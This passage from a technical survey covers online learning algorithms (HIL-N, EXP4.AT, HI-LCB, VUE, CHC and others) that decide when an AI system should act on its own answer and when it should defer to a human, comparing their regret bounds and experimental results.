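Achieving regret of order √n would require a different algorithm, because a better proof could not lower HIL-N's bound that far. Suppose the system is always right, so that the best threshold has zero loss. HIL-N still makes its random checks, and these add at least nβε to its regret, which is a third of its regret bound. With β at 0.3 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 440.

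The random checks come from label-efficient prediction, a problem in which the learner predicts in every round and can separately ask for the outcome of at most m rounds. With ε = m/n, the last two terms of the HIL-N bound give a regret of at most n√(2 ln(1/λmin)/m), which is about 1,050 for 1,000 questions in 10,000 rounds. If each question costs β, the total cost of questions and mistakes is of order n^(2/3) even with the best choice of m. No algorithm can improve on this order in general, because telling apart two options whose average costs differ by 1/√m takes about m outcomes, so a learner that sees only m outcomes can lose about n/√m by choosing the wrong one.

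The deferral cost β replaces the cost of acting instead of adding to it, so deferring costs much more than acting only when the learner needs few deferrals to tell which is better. If β is 0.3 and answers at some confidence level are wrong 29% of the time, the learner needs thousands of deferrals to find out which choice is better, but each costs only 0.01 more than acting on average. If the answers are wrong 1% of the time, each deferral costs 0.29 more on average, but a few dozen are enough to show that acting is better.

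### Apple tasting

A closely related problem, apple tasting, makes this advantage precise. A person looks at apples one by one and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, which gets feedback only on the emails it lets through, because users rarely check the rest.

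Deferring corresponds to tasting, and a wrong answer from the system corresponds to a good apple, since it is worth asking about. The costs need a small adjustment. In every round where the system is wrong, subtract β from the cost of both choices:

| | The system's answer is right | The system's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The learner acts | 0 | 1 − β |
| The learner defers | β | 0 |

This lowers the learner's and the benchmark's totals by the same amount, so regret doesn't change. When β is 1/2, either kind of mistake adds 1/2 to the total, compared with 1 in apple tasting, so regret in the deferral problem is exactly half as large.

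Raman and colleagues solve apple tasting with an algorithm called EXP4.AT. Like HIL-N, it uses exponential weights and makes random checks, but it learns from every tasting, planned or forced, and divides each observed mistake by the total probability of tasting in that round. With N candidate rules, its regret is at most 3√(n ln N).

For thresholds with β = 1/2, half of this is 1.5√(n ln N), or about 350 for 10,000 rounds and 256 candidates. The HIL-N bound is about 1,550. EXP4.AT makes a random check in 1.7% of rounds, compared with 10% for HIL-N.

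Raman and colleagues also prove a lower bound of √(dn/8), where d is the Littlestone dimension, and it holds even under full feedback. For thresholds on 256 points, d is 8, so every learner makes at least 100 more mistakes than the best threshold on some sequence of 10,000 cases. At β = 1/2, that is a regret of 50. The best possible guarantee for this example therefore lies between 50 and 350.

### A faster learner for any offloading cost

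The same proof method works for thresholds when β is not 1/2. Let d be the probability that the learner defers in a given round, including random checks. If the learner defers and the answer is wrong, it assigns a loss of 1/d to every threshold that would have acted. As before, it assigns a loss of β to the thresholds that would have deferred.

Adding the same amount to every threshold's charge doesn't change the odds of choosing one over another. The noise therefore depends only on how far the charges differ from their weighted average. If a share q of the weight is on thresholds that call for acting, the average squared difference is at most q(1 − q)/d when the answer is wrong. Since d is at least 1 − q, this is at most 1. When q is close to 1, the learner seldom sees an outcome and the charges are large, but almost all the weight is on thresholds that give the same decision. When the answer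 is right, the average squared difference is at most β²/4.

Random checks now have only one purpose, which is to stop any single charge from becoming so large that the proof's approximation fails. For this it is enough to set ε equal to η. A check costs something only when the answer is right, which is also when the noise is small. For β up to about 0.82, the two together contribute at most η per round, so

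C − L ≤ ln(1/λmin)/η + nη

With the best learning rate, this bound is 2√(n ln(1/λmin)), or about 470 in the example. Hiding the outcomes of acted cases therefore raises the bound to less than three times HIL-F's 167, while the HIL-N bound at β = 0.3 is almost eight times HIL-F's.

The bound also improves if the system is usually right and β is small. The number of rounds n can be replaced by

(number of wrong answers) + (number of right answers) × (β + β²/4)

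For a system that is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, tuning the learning rate to this sum gives a bound of about 290 when β is 0.3 and about 180 when β is 0.05. Always deferring when β is 0.05 has a total offloading cost of 500, so this bound is useful there, while the bound for HIL-N was not.

The published guarantees for HIL-N, H2T2 and Hedge-HI (the algorithm of Al Atat and colleagues) all have the slower n^(2/3) rate. For a single threshold, this rate is a limitation of the algorithms, since the problem itself allows a faster one.

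### Why two thresholds are harder

H2T2 can't be improved in the same way at every offloading cost. The reason is easiest to see with a feedback graph, a diagram that has one point for each choice and an arrow from one choice to another if making the first reveals the cost of the second. Raman and colleagues based EXP4.AT on an algorithm that Noga Alon and others published for such graphs in 2015. Alon's group also sorted the graphs into three classes:

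- Regret of order √n is possible if every choice either reveals its own cost or has its cost revealed by all the other choices.
- If some choice fails this test, but some other choice still reveals its cost, the rate is n^(2/3).
- If nothing reveals the cost of some choice, regret can grow in proportion to n.

With one threshold, the algorithm can only act or defer. Acting doesn't reveal its own cost, but deferring, the only other choice, reveals it, so the √n rate is possible. H2T2 can stay silent, raise the alarm or defer. Raising the alarm doesn't reveal whether silence would have been a mistake, which puts the graph in the class with the n^(2/3) rate.

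With the costs used in the H2T2 experiments, for example, silence and alarm are tied when each has an expected cost of about 0.41. If β is 0.6, deferring costs 0.19 more than either. A learner can find out which of the two has the slightly lower expected cost only by deferring, and it incurs this extra cost each time. This is the same problem as label-efficient prediction, so no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than n^(2/3).

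The argument fails when β is below 0.41. Deferring is then the best choice wherever silence and alarm are nearly tied, so the learner doesn't have to determine which of those two is better.

### When some threshold is perfect

Learning is simpler if some threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones exactly. Raman and colleagues give a rule for this case that needs no randomness and works for any finite set of candidates. The learner keeps every threshold that agrees with the outcomes so far, and defers whenever at least one of them would defer. It never acts on a wrong answer. Each unnecessary deferral rules out at least one threshold, so with scores in steps of 1/256 the learner makes at most 256 unnecessary deferrals, however many cases arrive.

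The rule is dangerous if the separation isn't perfect. Suppose the system happens to be right on one case with a score of 0.2. The learner then discards every threshold above 0.2 and acts on all later cases with scores of 0.2 or more. Because only deferred cases are checked, wrong answers among these cases are never detected. Random checks protect against this kind of mistake, so there is good reason to use them even when a system has no known errors.

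A learner that can choose the order of the cases does even better. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies this version and mentions a company that decides which job applicants to interview as it learns what to look for. For an overseer, the equivalent is a backlog of decisions that can wait. If some score threshold perfectly separates wrong answers from right ones, the learner can defer cases in order, starting with the lowest score, until it finds a right answer, and then act on the rest, making only one unnecessary deferral.

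When no rule is perfect, Devale and colleagues prove that regret is of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so the result covers both exact and rounded scores. The halving adversary from the previous section can't force higher regret, because the learner sees all the scores at the start.

### Several layers before the human

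A case may pass through several models before it reaches a person. A small model passes it to a larger one, which can answer it or pass it on, and only the last layer reveals whether the earlier answers were right. *Online Learning for Multi-Layer Hierarchical Inference under Partial and Policy-Dependent Feedback* (Zhang, Cha and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to this setting, with a cloud service or a human judge as the last layer.

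With several layers of models, passing a case on no longer guarantees that the learner sees the outcome, because a later model may keep it. The probability of feedback is the product of each layer's probability of passing the case on. If four layers each pass on 20% of their cases, 16 in 10,000 reach the human, and an algorithm like HIL-N would count each error it sees about 625 times. When Zhang's group routed cases at random, the share that reached the last layer fell from 1.46% with three layers to 0.02% with five.

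To fix this, they start from a running estimate of the cost, based on earlier cases of the same type, and use each outcome only to correct it. Suppose the estimated cost of acting is 0.3 and the learner sees one outcome in ten. It records a cost of 0.3 when it sees nothing, 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3 when it sees an error, and 0.3 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.7 when it sees a right answer. If 30% of the answers are wrong, the average recorded cost is still 0.3, and the variance is about 28% lower than if the learner recorded 10 for each error it saw and 0 otherwise.

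Zhang and colleagues prove that the correction does not increase the variance for a case if the estimate is at most twice that case's true cost. When a threshold acts on a right answer, the true cost is 0, so the condition fails for all of those cases. The method can still help on average, as it does in the example.

They tested it on 20,000 language and image tasks, with 23 open models spread across the layers. The ordinary method of dividing by the probability of feedback had an error rate of 34.3% with three layers and 32.2% with five. The corrected method reduced these to 31.7% and 29.2%. Of the tasks that every model got wrong, it sent about 45% to the last layer. The researchers generated the confidence scores randomly around a model's expected error rate, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with scores from real models.

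Zhang and colleagues give a regret bound of order √n for each layer. The bound requires the variance to stay bounded, which they ensure by making each layer route a fixed share of its cases at random. This random routing adds regret that grows in proportion to n, and the bound has no term for it. Reducing the share over time would lower that regret but make feedback from the last layer rarer, especially when there are many layers.

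## Faster learning when each confidence level has a stable error rate

HIL-N is designed to handle any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead assume that the confidence score takes one of K levels, and that at each level the system is wrong with a fixed but unknown probability, independently of other cases. The levels can still arrive in any order. The learner only has to estimate K error rates, and its regret can grow like ln n, while HIL-N's bound grows like n^(2/3). Saketos and colleagues use the same idea in KL-PBD, their algorithm for a human with a queue.

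The benchmark also changes to the best threshold for someone who knows the error rate at every level but can't foresee individual outcomes. If every answer is wrong with probability exactly β, acting and deferring have the same expected cost, so every learner has zero regret. Against the hindsight benchmark, regret in the same example grew like √n.

The accuracy gap Δ of a level is the distance between its error rate and β. If β is 0.3, a level where 10% of answers are wrong has a gap of 0.2, and so does a level where 50% are wrong. Making the wrong choice at a level adds Δ to the loss per case on average.

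### How HI-LCB works

The algorithm is HI-LCB, short for hierarchical inference with a lower confidence bound. With a known offloading cost, a round goes as follows:

1. The system produces an answer at some confidence level. The learner looks up m, the number of cases it has deferred at that level so far, and the share of them that the system had right.
2. It subtracts a margin of √(α ln t/m) from that share, where t is the number of the round and α is a constant above 1/2 that sets how cautious the learner is.
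3. It does the same for every lower level and takes the highest result as its cautious estimate of accuracy. This step relies on accuracy rising with confidence, so that a level is at least as accurate as the levels below it.
4. It acts if the cautious estimate is above 1 − β, and otherwise defers. It always defers the first case at a level.
5. If it deferred, it updates the count and the share for that level.

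Suppose β is 0.3, α is 1 and there is only one confidence level, at which the system is always right. The learner first acts after 42 right answers in a row. The margin then grows slowly with t, so the estimate occasionally falls below 0.7 and the learner asks again. It has deferred about 102 cases by round 10,000, 128 by round 100,000 and 154 by round 1,000,000. HIL-N, by contrast, makes random checks at a constant rate.

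If the offloading cost is random with an unknown mean, the learner subtracts a similar margin from the average cost so far and uses the result in place of β.

A lighter variant, HI-LCB-lite, leaves out step 3 and estimates each level's error rate only from cases at that level. It needs a fixed amount of computation per case, however many levels there are. Its decisions don't always follow a threshold. If few cases have had a score of 0.9, it may still defer new cases at that score while acting on cases at 0.7, which could puzzle an overseer.

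Neither version needs to know n in advance, and both are deterministic. An opponent that controlled the outcomes could exploit a deterministic rule, but here the opponent controls only the order of the confidence levels.

### Why the caution has to favour deferring

A greedy learner would skip the margin and act whenever the average error so far is below β. Suppose β is 0.3 and half of the answers at some level are wrong, so the learner should always defer. If it checks ten cases first, there is a 5.5% chance that at most two of them are wrong. It then acts on every later case at that level and sees no more outcomes, so it never discovers its mistake. Each of those cases adds 0.2 to its regret. Over 100,000 cases, this possibility alone adds about 1,100 to expected regret, and that amount grows in proportion to the number of cases.

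Bad luck in the other direction corrects itself. If the system is usually right but its first few answers are wrong, the learner keeps deferring, and the outcomes it sees by deferring raise the system's average accuracy.

Acting reveals nothing about how good that choice was, so HI-LCB uses a pessimistic estimate for acting and, when the offloading cost is unknown, an optimistic one for deferring. Many algorithms for similar problems instead choose whichever option could plausibly turn out best, which works because trying an option in those problems reveals how good it is.

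### Where the logarithm comes from

A learner that wrongly stops deferring at a confidence level can lose Δ on each of up to n cases. To keep this expected loss from growing with n, the probability of stopping wrongly has to be about 1/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent outcomes is too high by Δ or more with probability at most e^(−2mΔ²). This bound equals 1/n when m = ln n/(2Δ²). HI-LCB with α = 1 defers about twice that many cases, ln n/Δ².

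At a level where acting is right, each of these deferrals wastes Δ, so the regret is about ln n/Δ. For 100,000 rounds and β = 0.3:

| Accuracy gap Δ | Error rate | Deferrals to settle the level | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 288 | 58 |
| 0.02 | 28% | 28,800 | 576 |

A gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many deferrals, but each wastes only a tenth as much.

Confidence levels where the system should defer add very little regret, because deferring is also how the learner gets its information. Most of the regret therefore comes from asking the human about answers the system could have handled alone.

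Under full feedback, the logarithm would disappear, because a learner that used the plain average would still see the outcomes needed to correct a wrong choice. Its expected regret at a level with a gap of 0.2 would stay below 3, however many cases arrived.

The second row of the table requires 28,800 cases at one level. If only m cases arrive there, regret can't exceed mΔ, even if the learner makes the wrong choice every time. The worst gap is √(ln n/m), where mΔ equals ln n/Δ and regret is about √(m ln n). If n cases are spread evenly over K levels and every level has this worst gap, total regret is about √(Kn ln n). For 16 levels and 100,000 cases, that is about 4,300.

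Ignoring the logarithm, this worst case is √(Kn). No learner could avoid it if the error rates at different levels were unrelated, because m outcomes are too few to detect a gap of about 1/√m. The problem is easier when accuracy rises with confidence, since the learner only has to find the point where the error rate crosses β. The faster exponential-weights learner from the previous section has a bound of 2√(n ln K), or about 1,050 in this example. So HI-LCB has the advantage when the gaps are wide, but its guarantee may be weaker when many levels have error rates close to β.

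### The theorems

Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that with a known offloading cost, and for any order of arrivals, the regret of both versions is at most

(sum of 4α/Δ over the levels where acting is right) × ln n + a constant

The factor of 4 allows for bad luck. The proof requires the margin to shrink to Δ/2, which takes four times as many deferrals as shrinking it to Δ. If the algorithm also has to learn the cost, the 4 becomes 16, because there are then two uncertain estimates and each must be twice as precise.

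The constant doesn't grow with n, but it contains the factor 2α/(2α − 1), which is 2 when α is 1 and 26 when α is 0.52. The proof also has a gap, because it applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the number of deferrals at a level were fixed in advance, but it depends on the outcomes. Allowing for every possible number multiplies the failure probability by up to t. With this correction, the argument works for any α above 1, so the logarithmic rate still holds.

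Sharing evidence between levels improves the bound only when levels arrive at random with fixed frequencies. Suppose 1% of cases arrive at a high level with a gap of 0.25, 20% arrive at a lower level with a gap of 0.15, and acting is right at both. By itself, the high level would need about 184 deferrals over 100,000 rounds. The lower level needs about 512, but it is common enough to reach that number in about 2,560 rounds. Only about 26 cases arrive at the high level in that time, and once the lower level is settled, HI-LCB acts on both. The waste at the high level therefore falls from about 46 to 6. If levels arrive in an arbitrary order, this benefit can disappear because the high level may come first, before there is any evidence to share.

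In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) assume that a patient's risk of disease follows a logistic curve, so every test result helps to estimate the whole curve. Their method limits the rate of wrong predictions instead of assigning a penalty to each one.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order ln n for learners that don't know the error rate or the offloading cost. The bound holds because, as explained above, stopping too early risks losing Δ on almost every remaining case. Their proof uses a single level and an unknown cost, but the same argument works for a known cost. With a 10% error rate, β = 0.3 and 100,000 rounds, the argument gives a minimum of about 99 deferrals. HI-LCB needs about 288 with α = 1, or 150 with α = 0.52.

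### Tests on images

The experiments compare HI-LCB with Hedge-HI, the algorithm of Al Atat and colleagues, but not with HIL-N. Each run had 100,000 images, 16 score levels and an offloading cost of 0.5. The images came from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes. The published deferral rates and accuracies, with α at 0.52, imply the following totals:

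| Images | Algorithm | Deferred | Wrong answers acted on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Hedge-HI | 36,100 | 13,620 | 31,670 |
| ImageNet | HI-LCB | 45,000 | 8,860 | 31,360 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hedge-HI | 32,500 | 10,370 | 26,620 |
| CIFAR-10 | HI-LCB | 33,300 | 9,710 | 26,360 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hedge-HI | 49,300 | 14,580 | 39,230 |
| CIFAR-100 | HI-LCB | 62,000 | 7,720 | 38,720 |

HI-LCB's regret was much lower, but its total cost was only about 1% lower because even the best threshold would incur most of that cost. HI-LCB-lite's total cost was within 0.3% of HI-LCB's on each collection.

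The two algorithms reached similar totals in different ways. On CIFAR-100, HI-LCB acted on 47% fewer wrong answers and deferred about 1.9 more times for each error it avoided. At β = 0.5, one error counts as much as two deferrals, so the extra deferrals were only just worthwhile. An overseer who gives errors more weight should set a lower β, which would change how both algorithms behave.

Hedge-HI did better than HI-LCB over very short runs, when HI-LCB was still deferring almost everything. Regret rose with α, so the best results came from values just above 1/2, where the theorem's constant is largest. The researchers drew the images at random from fixed collections, so the error rate at each confidence level was stable by design.

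### When misses and false alarms have different costs

In *Learning to Offload with Low Regret under Asymmetric Misclassification Costs* (ICML 2026), Agarwal, Sutar and Moharir presented the first algorithm with logarithmic regret for yes-or-no questions where the two kinds of error have different costs. The regret bound for H2T2, the earlier algorithm for such costs, grows like n^(2/3). The new algorithm learns both the accuracy at each confidence level and the offloading cost, and they tested it on four real datasets.

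The logarithmic bound is for fixed gaps, so it is compatible with the previous section, where no algorithm could beat n^(2/3) regret if deferring costs more than both silence and alarm when those two are tied. Suppose β is 0.6 and, at some level, raising the alarm has an expected cost 0.02 lower than staying silent. Finding out which is better still takes on the order of ln n/Δ² deferrals, but each now adds about 0.2 to the regret instead of 0.02. Leaving out constants, the regret over 100,000 rounds is about 5,800 instead of 576.

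In general, regret at such a level grows like ln n/Δ² instead of ln n/Δ. A learner that stops trying to distinguish the options has regret of at most nΔ. These two expressions, ln n/Δ² and nΔ, are equal when Δ is (ln n/n)^(1/3). The regret is then n^(2/3) × (ln n)^(1/3), which matches the slower n^(2/3) rate apart from the logarithmic factor.

### Learning without a confidence score

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that has no confidence score and no answers of its own at the start. For example, a help desk has to match each question to one of N standard answers. A language model turns each question into an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents it as a point in d-dimensional space. The system can either guess or ask a human for the right answer, and it gets no feedback on its guesses.

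They assume that each answer covers a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Their algorithm, the Conservative Hull-based Classifier (CHC), stores the points the human has labelled. For each answer, it forms the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points with that answer. If a new question falls inside a hull, CHC gives that hull's answer, which must be right. Otherwise, it asks the human. CHC never makes a mistake, so its regret comes entirely from asking the human.

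In one dimension, each answer covers an interval, and CHC asks the human only when a point falls outside the range already seen for its answer. If m earlier points fell in the same interval, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1, so it is the lowest or the highest with probability 2/(m + 1). Summing over n questions and N answers shows that CHC sends at most 2N ln(n + 1) of the questions to the human. With two answers and 5,000 questions, that is at most about 34. Réveillard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have regret of a lower order than N ln n in one dimension, although the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 180.

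These rates are for regret against an oracle that knows every answer without offloading, a much stronger benchmark than the best threshold. Logarithmic regret is possible because the question's location fully determines the human's answer and the questions are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Without the second condition, an adversary could place each question halfway between the known regions, like the halving adversary from earlier, and force regret proportional to n.

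In d dimensions, the bound for CHC grows like (ln n)^d. The bound is of little use when d is large, because the hull of randomly placed points fills almost none of a region until the number of points is exponential in d. Language model embeddings often have a thousand dimensions or more.

A second algorithm, CC, assumes that questions form well-separated clusters, one for each answer. It asks a human until it has a good estimate of every cluster's centre, and then always gives the answer of the nearest centre. If the clusters are equally common and n is at most e^d, its regret is of order N ln N regardless of n. This is roughly the number of questions needed to see every answer at least once.

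A third algorithm, GHC, guesses on some questions that CHC would send to the human, at the risk of error. It guesses when the distance to the nearest hull is at most τ times the distance to the second nearest. With τ = 0, GHC is the same as CHC, and with τ = 1, it sends nothing to the human once every answer has appeared. Réveillard and colleagues have no regret bound for GHC, but they tested it on 5,000 artificial questions in a d-dimensional cube. The table shows how many questions went to the human after every answer had appeared at least once, using the best τ for each row.

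| Dimensions | Arrangement | CHC: questions | GHC: questions | GHC: wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | 59 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | Even | 1,476 | 722 | 12 |
| 10 | Even | 4,725 | 1,517 | 196 |
| 50 | Even | 4,981 | 4,569 | 35 |
| 4 | Clustered | 1,159 | 214 | 12 |
| 10 | Clustered | 4,400 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | Clustered | 4,989 | 0 | 0 |

Adding dimensions makes the problem nearly hopeless when the questions are spread evenly, but it makes the problem easier for GHC when they are clustered, probably because the clusters lie further apart.

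The main test on real data used 7,365 questions from Quora, in 1,103 groups that each share an answer. Asking a human cost 2 more than a right guess, and a wrong guess cost 11 more, so β was about 0.18. GHC's lowest total cost was 836, compared with 12,524 for asking every time. However, GHC started with one labelled question from each group, and its total excludes the 2,206 that asking a human for those labels would have cost. The result also depends heavily on τ. With the same embeddings, the total cost rose from 836 at τ = 0.9 to 1,476 at 0.8 and 4,048 at 1, and a new help desk would not know the best value in advance.

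The free labels matter even more on a collection of 99,785 questions from technical forums, in 74,519 groups. Three quarters of the questions were labelled before the test began.

### Where the error rate isn't stable

HI-LCB can fail if accuracy doesn't rise with confidence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that accuracy rose with confidence for three image classifiers, with rare exceptions, but a language model can repeat the same wrong answer every time and get a perfect self-consistency score. Suppose 90% of answers are right at a score of 0.7 but only 50% at a score of 1. Once HI-LCB has learned to act at 0.7, it applies the same accuracy estimate at 1 and acts there too. If 10,000 cases have a score of 1, it acts on about 5,000 wrong answers. HI-LCB-lite would keep deferring these cases because it estimates accuracy separately at each level.

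A level's error rate can also change because the mix of cases changes. Suppose a system that reads documents is wrong on 5% of invoices and 50% of contracts, and gives both a score of 0.8. If 20% of the documents at that score are contracts, the error rate is 14%, and acting is better on average than deferring when β is 0.3. If the share of contracts rises to 70%, the error rate becomes 36.5%, and deferring is better. Errors may also come in groups. Forty right answers to nearly identical questions are much weaker evidence than forty independent ones, but HI-LCB uses the same margin for both.

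Sudden changes are dangerous for HI-LCB because its later checks are rare. In the example with one level and a system that is always right, the checks after round 100,000 are about 9,500 rounds apart. If the error rate jumps to 50% just after a check, the learner acts on about 4,700 wrong answers before the next one. The first error it finds changes its estimate sharply, because the estimate rests on fewer than 130 outcomes. It then defers every case until it has observed at least six more right answers. CHC has no such protection, so if a company changes its refund policy, CHC keeps giving the old answer to every question inside the old region and never defers those questions to a human again.

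HIL-N would detect the errors sooner but take much longer to respond. After 100,000 right answers, the thresholds that tell the learner to act have a total cost 30,000 lower than those that tell it to defer. Once half the answers are wrong, this lead shrinks by only 0.2 per round, so the learner keeps acting on most cases for about 150,000 more rounds. Its regret bound still holds during that time, because the best fixed threshold for the whole stream would also have told it to act.

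## Counting mistakes and questions separately

With a single offloading cost, a learner can offset mistakes by asking fewer questions. Suppose a million cases arrive with the same confidence score, and 20% of the system's answers are wrong. If the offloading cost β is 0.3, acting on every case has a total cost of 200,000, while deferring every case has a total cost of 300,000. A learner with low regret will therefore act on about 200,000 wrong answers. An overseer who finds this unacceptable can lower β, but it is hard to predict how many mistakes a given β will lead to.

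The alternative is to count mistakes and questions separately and ask which pairs of totals a learner can guarantee. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) answered this in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* for the case where the learner gets feedback only when it defers.

### A benchmark that never errs

The learner chooses among a finite set of rules. For each possible case, a rule either gives an answer or defers, so a threshold is one kind of rule. The benchmark is the rule that defers least often among those that make no mistakes on the whole sequence. At least one rule qualifies, because the set always includes the rule that defers every case. The learner's excess questions are its deferrals minus the benchmark's.

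On the eight cases from the first section, only a threshold above 0.90 avoids all four wrong answers, so the benchmark defers all eight cases. Without the wrong answer at 0.90, the benchmark's threshold would be just above 0.50, and it would defer four of the remaining seven. A single confident mistake can therefore make the benchmark defer every case, and a learner that always defers then has no mistakes and no excess questions.

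The algorithm is called VUE, short for "versioned uniform explorer". It starts with all the rules, and a round goes as follows:

1. A case arrives, and the learner looks at what each surviving rule would do.
2. If all the surviving rules agree, the learner does the same.
3. If they disagree, the learner defers with probability ε, the exploration rate. Otherwise it acts on an answer that at least one surviving rule would give.
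4. After a random check in step 3, it discards every rule that would have acted on a wrong answer.

With thresholds, the learner only has to remember the highest score at which a check has found a wrong answer. It defers every case at or below that score. It also defers a random share ε of the cases above that score and acts on the rest.

The benchmark is always one of the surviving rules, so when they all defer, it defers too. Only the random checks can therefore add excess questions, and the average number of excess questions is at most εn.

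Mistakes are limited because a rule that is about to err disagrees with the benchmark, which triggers step 3. The learner then has a probability ε of catching and discarding the rule, so each faulty rule can cause at most 1/ε mistakes on average. If ε is n^(−μ), a single doubtful rule leads to at most n^μ mistakes and n^(1−μ) excess questions. Gangrade and colleagues prove such a guarantee for every μ above 0 and up to 1, apart from factors that depend on the number of rules and the logarithm of n. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each case after seeing the learner's earlier decisions.

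### Why the curve is tight

For the lower bound, suppose all cases look alike and the learner faces one of two situations. In the first, the system is always right, so the benchmark always acts and every question is an excess question. In the second, each answer is wrong with probability 1/K, and the benchmark always defers.

A learner that asks K questions in the first situation sees exactly the same outcomes in the second until one of its questions reveals an error. With probability about 1/e, or 37%, none of the K questions does. The learner then behaves as if the system were always right and acts on about n/K wrong answers. Its expected number of mistakes is therefore at least about 0.37 × n/K, so the product of mistakes and excess questions can't be much below 0.37n.

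Gangrade and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, with a somewhat smaller constant. For a million cases and one doubtful rule, the guarantees are as follows:

| μ | Exploration rate ε | Excess questions, at most | Mistakes, at most | Mistakes no learner can rule out with that many questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3.2% | 31,600 | 32 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 370 |
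| 3/4 | 0.003% | 32 | 31,600 | 11,000 |

### Many rules and imperfect rules

With N rules, the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of up to N − 1. In the worst case that Gangrade and colleagues give for VUE, the rules are thresholds, and an opponent presents wrong answers at the lowest score until a check finds one, then repeats this at each higher score in turn. With 256 thresholds and ε at 0.001, the bound is 255,000 mistakes in a million cases. Raising ε to 0.016 balances the two bounds at about 16,000 each. Gangrade and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could avoid most of this increase.

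Thresholds lead to far fewer mistakes if the wrong answers arrive in random order. Once checks have sampled m wrong answers, the next wrong answer scores higher than all of them with probability 1/(m + 1). If 100,000 of the million answers are wrong and ε is 0.001, VUE acts on at most about 5,200 of the wrong ones, however many thresholds there are.

For independent cases, Gangrade and colleagues also give a variant whose bound depends on the logarithm of N. However, for a million cases, the constants and logarithms in this bound multiply to more than 2,000, so it improves on a factor of N − 1 only when there are more than about 2,400 rules.

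The researchers tested this variant with 600 rules on CIFAR-10 and on a set of sensor readings. In the second test, the system had readings from 8 of 16 sensors, and deferring gave it the answer of a model that used all 16. None of the 600 rules was free of mistakes, so the researchers replaced the original benchmark with the rule that made the fewest mistakes, and they allowed rules a small share of errors before discarding them. The learner deferred about as often as the benchmark rule or less. In runs of 500 cases, it came close to the best combinations of mistakes and deferrals available in hindsight. The proofs don't cover this relaxed version, which is the one most real systems would need.

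### The price as a point on the curve

Each value of β corresponds to one point on the curve. The learner's cost above the benchmark is its mistakes plus β times its excess questions. With one doubtful rule, this cost is at most 1/ε + βεn, and the bound is smallest when ε = 1/√(βn). The learner then makes at most √(βn) mistakes and asks at most √(n/β) excess questions, a ratio of 1/β questions per mistake between the two bounds.

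For a million cases and β = 0.3, that is about 550 mistakes and 1,830 questions. The first row of the table, with 32 mistakes and 31,600 questions, requires β = 0.001. In general, n^μ mistakes correspond to β = n^(2μ − 1).

If β stays fixed as the number of cases n grows, total mistakes and total questions both grow like √n, so μ = 1/2. To keep μ at 1/4, β must fall like 1/√n. One mistake would then count as much as 1,000 questions over a million cases, and as much as 10,000 questions over a hundred million. The last row of the table would require β to be 1,000, which isn't sensible because one question would then count as much as 1,000 mistakes.

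This conversion works only if the benchmark never errs, but the usual benchmark for a priced learner may err whenever that lowers its total cost. In the opening example, with ε at 0.001, VUE acts on about 1,000 wrong answers before a check finds one, then defers the remaining 995,000 or so cases. At β = 0.3, its total cost is about 300,000, compared with 200,000 for always acting, but it makes about 1,000 mistakes instead of 200,000.

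Gangrade and colleagues also analyse a priced learner that weights the rules by their past costs. It can make up to (2 ln N)/ε mistakes, plus 2β for each question the never-erring benchmark asks. If the benchmark asks 100,000 questions and β is 0.3, the second term alone allows 60,000 mistakes. Lowering β reduces that term but makes the learner slower to drop rules that defer too often. The best balanced guarantee is of order n^(2/3) for both totals, compared with √n for VUE, but it depends only on the logarithm of N.

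### When no mistake is allowed

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced an earlier framework of the same name, in which the learner must be right whenever it answers. The learner can instead say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and it sees the true answer each time it does. The framework assumes that some rule in a known set is always right.

With N rules and no noise, the learner can proceed much as it did with a perfect threshold. It asks whenever the surviving rules disagree, and it needs at most N − 1 questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 questions to predict fights, even though 1,024 different groups could turn up.

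In other problems, forbidding mistakes can require many more questions. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 bank accounts is fraudulent, and the learner must decide whether each payment goes to that account. If it may never be wrong, it has to ask about every new account until it finds the fraudulent one, which can take 1,023 questions. If it is allowed one mistake, it can answer "not fraudulent" every time until that is wrong. That mistake identifies the account, so the learner never has to ask a question.

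This example is adapted from *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010). The one permitted mistake is a payment to the fraudulent account, which is the error an overseer would want to prevent. The example depends on the learner seeing the true answer in every round. If the learner saw the answer only when it deferred, it would never discover its mistake and would approve every later payment to the same account.

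Sayedi and colleagues show that a few mistakes save a great many questions for any finite set of rules. With k mistakes allowed and N rules, the learner needs at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1)) questions. For a million rules:

| Mistakes allowed | Questions, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

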